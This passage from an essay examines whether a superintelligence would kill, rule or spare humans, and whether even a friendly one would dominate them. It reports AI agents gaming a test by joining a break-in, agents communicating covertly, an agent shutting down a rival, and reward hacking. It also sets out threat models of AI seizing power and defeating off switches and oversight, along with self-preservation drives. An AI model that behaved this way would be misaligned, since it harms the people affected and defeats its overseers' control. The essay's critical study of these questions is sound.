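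But Stockfish doesn't try to win anything beyond the game it is playing, and it stops when that game ends. An AI could be just as tenacious about curing a cancer and have no use for the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky replies that a trained AI would probably end up with a jumble of goals, and that more energy would always serve at least one of them a little better. This may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than the prediction that companies will build tenacious machines.

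Soares also has a reason unrelated to energy for expecting the AI to kill people. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might become a serious rival. Killing them for that reason would be elimination, similar to the campaign against wolves. Another commenter replied that the AI could guard people instead, because several AI guards for every human would take almost none of its resources. People would then survive, but under very close control.

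The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small example of AI systems doing harm while pursuing another goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks were impossible. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the investigators concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

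The agents wanted something from Hugging Face's computers, much as the mining companies wanted the nickel under Halmahera. But the investigation doesn't describe any wish to run the company, use its staff or put it out of business, so the case looks more like neglect than an attempt to rule. The case is limited evidence about what a more powerful AI would do. The investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and the investigators had to rely on other AI agents, which made mistakes, to read most of the records.

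### Ruled while they are useful

An AI might also seek power over people deliberately. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument for expecting this. The argument begins with the observation that money, knowledge and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal. For example, an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers.

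A superintelligence might get this power by trading stocks, spreading misinformation or inventing weapons. Less capable systems might get it through numbers, since software is easy to copy and the copies could cooperate. People might also give AI this power, for example by letting it control military drones. The AI would then come into conflict with people who wanted the same resources or might interfere with its plans. Companies might build such a system anyway, because they were racing one another or because it behaved well until they released it.

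If the AI still needed human workers after taking control, it would have reason to feed them and to stop them from rebelling. This would be active domination, combining control with exploitation. A fairly weak AI could be especially brutal. Christiano suggests that such a system might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out some of the threats. It might also find killing people easier than making sure they were harmless.

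For this to happen, the AI must be strong enough to overpower people but not yet able to replace them. That is possible, since slaveholders were in the same position. A more doubtful assumption is that the AI will have goals that make seizing power worth the trouble. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that safety depends on the goals AI systems actually develop. Power may help with most imaginable goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. Eric Drexler argues that they could build very capable systems without any goals that would make seizing power worthwhile.

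This objection is stronger than the one about a drive to dominate, because it also applies to an AI that would want power only as a means. But it isn't very reassuring. Systems that pursue goals are good at long, complicated tasks, so companies have a reason to build them. Training might also produce goals that nobody intended.

### Handing over the work

AI could also end up with power over people without seizing it, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, organisations that switch to it will outcompete those that don't. As companies and governments need people less, they have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to object.

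The people left behind would be like the copper miners whose company found a cheaper mine. They would depend on organisations that no longer needed them, and neglect would harm them even though nobody had set out to. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, builds on this idea but imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. It makes better decisions than people do, so they let it choose their jobs, their dinners and eventually whom they date. They get out of practice at deciding, which makes the AI's choices look better still. Institutions then come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who can't manage their own affairs. (Whether such a guardian would be a master is a separate question.)

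Krook assumes that people will give up a decision once an AI can make it better, and thinks it would become illogical for them not to. But people often keep decisions that somebody else could make better. Parents don't usually ask an expert to name their baby, and many people would rather choose their own husband than have a better match chosen for them. People can also delegate a task without losing the skill, as pilots do when they practise flying by hand. These objections are stronger for private life than for business. A company that keeps a slower human in charge may lose its customers, even if its staff prefer to make the decisions themselves.

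AI research shows how quickly people can hand over work to AI when competition is fierce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to its most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Human researchers were still in control and used AI largely as an assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's claim that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks.

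The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the figure were right, a company that stopped using the model would need about 12 times as many of these employees to do the same work. The cost of leaving would be too high for most companies, even though nobody had forced them to start using it.

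At this stage the company depends on AI roughly as a hospital depends on a generator. It would depend on the AI's goodwill only if the AI could decide to stop helping and people could not replace it or make it continue.

### Spared out of slight concern

Humans spare some animals because they care about them a little. Christiano thinks an AI might spare people for the same reason, even if its developers had failed to give it the goals they wanted. His argument starts with how little the AI would give up by doing so. He guesses that a superintelligence would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month.

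A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observes that people would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had even one weak preference of this kind about humans, that preference might be enough to save them.

The comparison can be put as a simple inequality. Let *g* be the share of its resources that an AI would gain by killing people, and *c* the share it would give up to keep them alive. It spares them if:

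*c* > *g*

The two sides disagree about *c*, but hardly at all about *g*. Yudkowsky expects *c* to be zero unless developers solve the problem of making an AI care, and he doesn't think they can. On *g*, his figure for the sunlight falls within Christiano's range. He also describes a way to keep people alive that would use less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

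He also argues that a machine wouldn't come to care about people by luck. If Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before paying for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Christiano replies that an AI's preferences wouldn't be random, because people would have created it, dealt with it and been important in the world it grew up in. He can think of many ways such a mind might come to care slightly about them, and no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't.

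Soares says that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But in his reply to Christiano he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". He doubts that the people who exist now would benefit. A human who wanted to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and might change the animals a great deal to do it. An AI that was fond of people might similarly replace them with a version it liked better, as people who were fond of dogs bred pugs.

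This seems to be the best objection to relying on slight concern. Christiano's arithmetic shows that an AI with a weak preference for keeping people could satisfy it with a small share of its resources, but not that the AI would prefer people as they are or let them live as they wish. An AI could also slightly dislike humans, and removing them would take just as little.

Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, mostly for reasons other than indifference. He thinks the most likely reason is a war between AI systems. A machine with no rivals would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but a machine at war could lose everything. Slight concern for people is therefore least likely to protect them during such a war, when they are in most danger.

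Another commenter gave a rough 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest as well:

0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.33

The commenter later revised both mass death and extinction to "notably less likely".

Part of the disagreement is about which outcomes matter. Soares accepts that humanity might survive on a small scale, on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but says he hasn't thought about it much because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. One critic answered that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed. If so, a 50 per cent chance of survival is very different from none, and a writer who tells the public to expect certain death needs to be right.

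People already spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on gorillas, yet Grauer's gorillas declined by about 60 per cent because the people who cared about them couldn't stop the people who wanted meat. This suggests that slight concern would protect humans only if the AI that felt it could also restrain any others. Humans would then depend almost completely on a small amount of goodwill.

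### Machines that people train

Gorillas had no influence over what humans would want, but some humans came to care about them anyway. AI developers can try to train an AI to care about humans. This makes its goodwill more likely than if its goals were arbitrary, but training doesn't always teach what the developers intend.

Bales and colleagues describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Its developers made the mistake of rewarding it for scoring points, so it steered in circles to collect them and didn't finish the race. Another AI had to collect virtual apples while monsters attacked it. It learned in training to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places without monsters, where the habit made no sense. Neither system had learned anything like hostility. If a superintelligence went wrong in a similar way, it would more naturally neglect people than wish to rule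 them.

People have this influence only while they do the designing. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributes most of the acceleration to AI and sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

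If AI systems took over the design of their successors, people would influence those successors only through the earlier systems. Bales and colleagues cite Salib's argument that an AI could be reluctant to improve itself, because it too might be unable to control the goals of the improved version.

### Chips and horses

Humans have never needed gorillas to survive, but AI systems still rely on human industry, so an AI that killed everyone this year would soon stop working. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* reports that the future of Anthropic and its competitors depends heavily on the supply of chips and components, and that manufacturers can't keep up with demand.

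As long as machines need people to build and repair them, an AI with hostile aims has a strong reason to bargain with people, deceive them or put them to work, and eliminating them would defeat its own aims. People lose this leverage once machines can build and repair other machines without them. Nobody knows when that will be, but it may take much longer than writing better software, because someone has to build the factories.

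Some people hope that trade would protect humans even then. They rely on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. With trade, each makes more of what it is relatively good at, and they need only 25 and 45 hours.

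But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and doesn't compare trading with a neighbour to taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Soares points out that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. If human labour also became worth less than the cost of keeping people alive, exploitation would end, and people would need either the AI's goodwill or some protection that didn't depend on it.

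### More than one machine

There may be many advanced AI systems, with different owners and goals. Systems that aimed to protect people might then oppose any that aimed to harm them, as guards in the Virungas oppose poachers. People would be safer as long as the protective systems were strong enough and continued to protect them.

In 2026, AI systems were seen both cooperating and fighting. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. One, running Mythos 5, shut down a rival. The test was meant to bring out extreme behaviour, so it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

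Neither cooperation nor conflict among machines is obviously good for people. Machines that cooperated might do so in ways that harm people, and machines that fought might ruin the planet even if none of them had any aims concerning humans.

A more hopeful argument is that AI systems would want secure property rights. Each might fear becoming the weaker party one day, and so support a rule against robbing the weak. If the rule covered people, it would limit the machines' power over them even if no machine cared about people. But the machines could write a rule that covered only themselves, as humans did with their elaborate laws against taking one another's land, which for most of history gave gorillas no protection.

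### People who control the machines

Gorillas could never control humans, but people may keep control of AI. If they do, the machines won't have the power over their controllers that the gorilla argument assumes, but those controllers may have it over everyone else. A government or company with sole control of a superintelligence could decide the fate of other humans much as humans decide the fate of gorillas, unless courts, voters or rivals could still restrain it. Other people would have to worry about the ordinary human motives of those in charge, including the wish to rule.

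It isn't clear how long humans will keep control of AI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. According to ITmedia, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection will weaken as models improve, and safeguards or training would have to keep the risk low instead.

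Developers could also give themselves more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers worldwide to voluntarily slow their work on the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

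## Would a friendly superintelligence still be a master?

Suppose developers do slow down, and the extra time lets them build a superintelligence that sincerely cares about people and goes on caring. It cures diseases, prevents wars and never gives anyone an unwelcome order. Minsky, in his remark about pets, treated something like this as the lucky outcome. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, because people would have a master.

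### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow builds on Pettit's account of freedom, in an argument with five steps:

1. People are free only if no other agent can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices.
3. People couldn't stop it, so it would interfere or hold back entirely as it pleased.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wanted to do, but it would still have the same power.
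5. Therefore people wouldn't be free even if the superintelligence were friendly.

Sparrow takes the third step of his argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to outwit any attempt to limit its power. He doesn't claim to know whether one will ever exist. But his argument is a problem for anyone who shares Bostrom and Yudkowsky's fears, because a friendly superintelligence would have the same power that makes an unfriendly one frightening.

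The first step is easier to reject. Kramer and Carter think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people would be almost completely free if a superintelligence was almost certain never to interfere with them. But Sparrow points to a harm that Kramer and Carter could also recognise. People who weren't sure the superintelligence would stay friendly would try to please it, as dogs and cats please the owners who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

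*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a small, existing version of this. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements on another device might give the surprise away. He has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do, even though nobody has interfered with him.

### Could better motives leave people free?

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a master even if it interfered only when this was in people's interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On his view, power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can resist it when they think it isn't serving them.

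A superintelligence would still be a master even if it asked people what they wanted and carried it out, like a civil service that leaves the decisions to parliament. Sparrow thinks this proposal has some merit, but he says that a government's power must be "hostage to reason". The government has to listen to its citizens' reasons, and the citizens have to be able to stop it if its own reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen very well, and could even hold a referendum before every decision and always respect the result. But it would respect the result only because it chose to, just as a kind slaveholder could choose to poll his slaves and do what they wanted.

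A third proposal is to build a machine that never wants to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes two versions. In one, the machine could harm people if it wanted to, but it is certain never to want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be subject to the machine's will. In the other, the machine's design prevents it from ever wanting to harm people. That would preserve human freedom, but Sparrow doubts anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If the designers succeeded but had misunderstood people's interests, their mistake would be permanent.

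The difference between these two machines may be smaller than it sounds. By Pettit's standard, an inner restraint counts as a check only if it is disabling. One test is to ask what the machine would do if somebody tampered with its memory, or if another machine gave it a clever argument for getting rid of people. If it would then turn on people, they have been relying on its goodwill, however steady that was, but if nothing of this kind could make it do so, they have a protection that works much like a check. Real machines would probably fall in between, and it would be very hard to test where.

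Sparrow also wonders whether a machine that can't form certain desires would be an agent. If it weren't, it might not be able to dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton summarises, think that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because an algorithm has no will of its own and its decisions don't vary with mood or hunger. But they add that citizens need control over the officials who use the algorithm, because otherwise it may pass on the will of its creators. A superintelligence without a will would therefore not be a master, but the people who directed it might be.

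Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become a machine's pets, but he would regard this as a threat, not something to look forward to. He also suspects that the field ignores the problem of power because much of its money comes from technology fortunes. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

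### The comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why Sparrow's argument matters by comparing the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. Passengers normally weigh a small chance of a crash against a good chance of arriving safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they could stay at home without working out the odds. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, they could decide not to build one without estimating how likely it is to be friendly, provided that the alternatives aren't worse.

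Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, then applies the same reasoning to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. God's goodness follows from this definition, because such a being would always know the best thing to do and no irrational influence could stop it from acting accordingly. This God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could prevent it. So if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist.

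Sparrow's replies all seem to apply to God too. If benevolence doesn't stop a machine from dominating people, it doesn't stop God either. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed. Nobody could pass Pettit's eyeball test with God. Luck also uses the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about agency. A perfectly good God can't have an immoral desire, and most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet we consider both God and these people agents.

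Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, including some who don't believe in God. They can't consistently accept every step of Sparrow's argument.

But someone could also accept the conclusion that God dominates people, even if he does them no harm. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and cover him with sores, to test whether he will stay faithful. Job complains that his accuser is also his judge, and that nobody stands above them both to settle the matter. He is objecting to God's power as well as to his own suffering, because he would have had nobody to appeal to even if God had left him alone.

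God's goodness may even make it harder for Job to protest. If he believes God can't do wrong, he can't in good conscience accuse God of injustice. Similarly, people might stop objecting to the decisions of a superintelligence with a reputation for always being right, and so lose one of the few ways they had of noticing that something had gone wrong.

The comparison also ignores the difference between hoping that someone exists and creating them. A citizen might be glad to find her country governed by a wise king and still vote against setting up a monarchy, because her grandchildren would have to live under later kings who might not be wise. Luck's God is good by definition, but the developers of a superintelligence would have to find out whether it was good, perhaps after it had become too powerful to stop. So the comparison challenges the claim that any dominating agent is bad to have around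 much more than it challenges Sparrow's advice not to build one.

### Two futures

Luck answers that people shouldn't want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and become extremely decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one.

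In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops humanity from doing this. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though it is the one in which the machine dominates people.

He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something remains able to stop them when stopping them is right. Such a machine wouldn't stop every wrong. For example, it would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, but not burn the child with a cigarette.

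Luck seems right about which future is better. But republicans already think somebody should be able to stop people from killing others. On Pettit's view, a law against murder interferes with murderers without dominating them, as long as citizens control the law. In Luck's story, nobody can restrain humanity, so the aliens are at its mercy. The machine rescues them but then has them at its own mercy, because nothing would stop it if it changed its mind. The story gives a reason to want a check on humanity, but it would support an unchecked machine only if no other check were available.

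Luck also assumes that the machine judges correctly. We could add a third future in which the machine mistakes a harmless human project for an atrocity and stops it. People in the second and third futures would have much the same evidence, since a machine far cleverer than they are would have overruled them and assured them that this was for the best. The decadent people in the second future would presumably also think the machine was mistaken.

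Even when the machine is right, people may have lost something. Luck appeals to Gheaus's work on parents, but Gheaus thinks domination is a real harm that the benefits of family life can outweigh. Luck claims that if a friendly superintelligence of the right kind were bad, it wouldn't be because people had less freedom. Suppose a captain saves a drowning man and then keeps him on board as a servant for life. The man is much better off than if he had drowned, but he still has a complaint against the captain. The futures Luck describes show only that domination can be worth putting up with, which is weaker than his conclusion. He also isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

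### When the gap in ability is the problem

Republicans usually respond to domination by changing institutions. If a husband has too much power over his wife, they change the marriage law, and if a minister has too much power, they might give it to a court or a committee. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the power comes from a gap in ability. A legislature can replace a minister or rewrite the office's rules, but neither would make a superintelligence less able to get its way.

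Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Central bankers know much more about monetary policy than most legislators. But legislators can see whether prices are rising too fast, call the bankers in to explain themselves and appoint different ones. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators can still replace a bank's leaders for bad results even when its reasoning is hard to follow.

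He then imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. It tries to do this job properly, the law lets human institutions suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. But all these safeguards require people to judge for themselves how well the machine is doing. If it understands the work far better than they do, they may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one or know when to suspend it, so the safeguards would tend to fail together.

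Some of this might be a technical problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program called COMPAS when sentencing criminals, although its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood the program if they had seen how it worked. Rost distinguishes this kind of secrecy from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI might solve the problem of secrecy, but not the problem of reasoning that people can't follow.

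People could try to judge a superintelligence by its results, as patients judge a medicine they don't understand. Rost considers this the most promising approach, but a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict which measurements people would use and influence those measurements.

He expects the limits on its job to weaken too. Legislators who saw how well it performed would have good reasons to give it more work. In an emergency it might go beyond its mandate, and people might approve this afterwards because it had helped. People could end up with very little left to decide even if no single decision along the way was foolish or undemocratic.

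Still, greater ability doesn't by itself give an agent power. A chess grandmaster in a locked cell may be much cleverer than the guard but unable to get out. A superintelligence would need some way to act on the world, such as money, machinery or people who would do what it asked. Those who expect it to outwit its guards think it would find a way, but that is a further step in the argument.

Republican reform also has a clear target before anyone builds a superintelligence, because companies and governments still hold the power to create a master. Legislators can license them, inspect them or forbid them to go ahead. Sparrow's advice to stop is a reform of this kind. Rost's problem would begin once the machine existed and people could no longer switch it off.

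### Checks set up beforehand

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, doesn't think the obvious check on a superintelligence, an off switch, would work. In an interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he argued that a superintelligence would only need to tell the person in charge of the switch that using it would cut the electricity and starve the world, and that person would leave it on. The warning might be true, as Minsky pointed out about computers that run an economy.

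An automatic switch would avoid the problem of persuasion. A check doesn't need intelligence to work, just as a good lock can keep out a burglar without any. But the locksmith has to know roughly what burglars will try, and a superintelligence would presumably think of methods that its designers hadn't.

Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligence might accept correction from people. It might want to, in which case people would still depend on its goodwill. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a machine that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the kind of machine people were worried about. He adds a fourth, that the machine might work out that it does better when people trust it. That would be closer to self-interest than to a check on its power, and would last only as long as the trust was useful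 to it.

The Romans had a similar problem when they gave dictators sweeping powers for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence might face no such pressure, except from other machines.

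Rost thinks that several superintelligences with different objectives might be able to check one another. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning against people, and that any one of them could restrain the other two. If they fail independently, the chance that all three turn is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the machines are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they will probably all turn against people together, so the chance of that is still about 0.1. Having several machines therefore helps most if their designs differ and they can't easily make agreements with each other. In 2026, OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, which suggests that such agreements may be hard to prevent.

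This arrangement would be a check on each machine, because it would work even if that machine stopped caring about people. But it wouldn't be a check on the machines as a group. By Lovett's standard, three machines that couldn't coordinate might not collectively dominate people, but people, like the guarded gorillas, would still depend on at least one member of the stronger group continuing to want to protect them.

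### The mother and the baby

Hinton himself proposed giving up on keeping AI under human command in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any intelligent AI agent to develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, and that he thinks trying to dominate such a machine is the wrong approach. He says engineers should instead give it something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

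Hinton told Zhao that technology executives see themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and leaves the details to a clever crew. He considers this hopeless once the crew is much cleverer than the captain. A different solution evolved for babies, whose mothers can't bear the sound of crying, get hormonal rewards for looking after them, and genuinely care about them. If engineers could build a machine that cared more about people than about itself, it would be able to take over but wouldn't want to.

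The machine could presumably rewrite its own code to remove the instinct, but Hinton thinks it would choose not to. He says most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, even if their baby's crying would then stop bothering them, because they know the baby would suffer.

A maternal instinct would make the machine's goodwill toward people firmer, but it wouldn't give them a check on its power. A baby's crying influences its mother only while she cares about the baby. The instinct also wouldn't make the machine unable to interfere with people at will, which Pettit requires for freedom from domination, because on Hinton's own account the machine could remove the instinct but wouldn't want to.

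Firmer goodwill could still be extremely valuable. Suppose people have a 0.99 chance of surviving the century if a superintelligence goes on caring about them, and a 0.05 chance if it stops. These figures are invented, as are the chances that the caring lasts, which are 0.9 with ordinary training and 0.999 with maternal instincts. Then:

survival with ordinary training = (0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.896

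survival with maternal instincts = (0.999 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.989

People are far safer in the second case, but their dependence on the machine's goodwill is 0.94 in both. If Hinton's proposal could be carried out, someone who cares only about probabilities would consider it nearly a complete solution, but Pettit would say that people still had a master.

Human babies don't depend only on their mothers' instincts. In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports that Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their babies. This pressure is an ordinary check on mothers, and it can influence even one whose instincts have failed. Hinton suggests a counterpart for machines when he says that only other "AI mothers" could control a rogue one. Without other AI mothers, a single failure would be much worse than in a human family,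 because everybody would have the same mother.

Hinton admits he doesn't know how engineers could build such an instinct, but he thinks governments would cooperate on the problem because none of them wants AI to take over. Each country could test methods on its own best system and share what worked without revealing how to make AI smarter. He also points out that people disagree about values, so asking AI to align with everyone is like asking for a line parallel to two others that cross at right angles. The maternal model doesn't remove this difficulty, since a mother of two can't always give both children what they want. A machine that cared for everyone would likewise have to choose between people whose wishes conflicted.

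Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher who has known Hinton for many years, thinks he has framed the problem wrongly. She told Egan that AI should preserve human dignity and agency, and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Her objection is a good one if AI remains a tool, but Hinton is talking about a machine that people can no longer control, and refusing to be its babies wouldn't restore control. Still, Li is right that people would want more than safety from it. Babies grow up, and good mothers help them manage on their own. People might never become a superintelligence's equals, so the most a motherly machine could do is let them run their own affairs, as a kind owner might let a slave.

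Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, would prefer people and AI to form collaborative relationships. Such relationships might suit AI systems that still need something from people. Once the systems don't, it's hard to see what besides their own goodwill would keep the collaboration going.

### What the ants would ask for

All these proposals assume that people could at least tell a willing superintelligence what they wanted. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, doubts this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He points out that nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so he imagines instead that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the servants. He assumes the humans are loyal and asks what the ants should have told them to do.

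In the first memoir, the humans do jobs that ants can understand. They build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They never study anything else, so when a disease breaks out they don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans may do anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants to spear them there. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they don't know what a farm is.

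Conitzer then considers restrictions that might prevent such disasters. One lets the humans learn about disease but not act on what they learn. Another lets them only pass on information. A third lets them do only things that an ant would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the others. Under all three, the humans identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but can't use a fungicide.

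In the last two memoirs, the humans have much more freedom. In one, they may do anything except change the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, who stay in the same hills on Earth and don't know that other planets exist. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, but the engineers build the spaceships anyway.

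The Council's question may not have an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be very different from the ants the Council is supposed to serve. Conitzer suspects that the Council would follow its own views about what is good for ants. It would then make all the important decisions, even though it never wanted to rule. Sparrow worried that a superintelligence might consult people and then ignore them, whereas Conitzer's Council does its best to follow the ants' wishes, but the ants have no wishes about most of what it has to decide.

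Conitzer discusses the possibility that humans would not be as far below a superintelligence as ants are below humans. It might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that human understanding extends that far, noting that people still find quantum physics counterintuitive after a century. He thinks it more realistic that people will first face AI that is vastly better than they are at some things, such as engineering, and worse at others.

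Unlike ants, people can recognise that they don't understand something. A patient who knows little about surgery can still ask whether an operation is reversible and what she will be able to do afterwards, and can refuse it. People could similarly tell a superintelligence to explain its plans as well as it can, do nothing irreversible without their agreement, and stop when they say so. They could give these instructions without imagining every option in advance.

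But the machine would choose the explanations, and if Hinton is right about its powers of persuasion, it could probably get people to agree to almost anything. The instructions would also have a drawback even if the machine followed them scrupulously. People who refused every plan they couldn't understand might refuse a cure for a disease that was killing them, and the machine would have to let them die, much as the humans in the memoirs had to leave the fungus alone.
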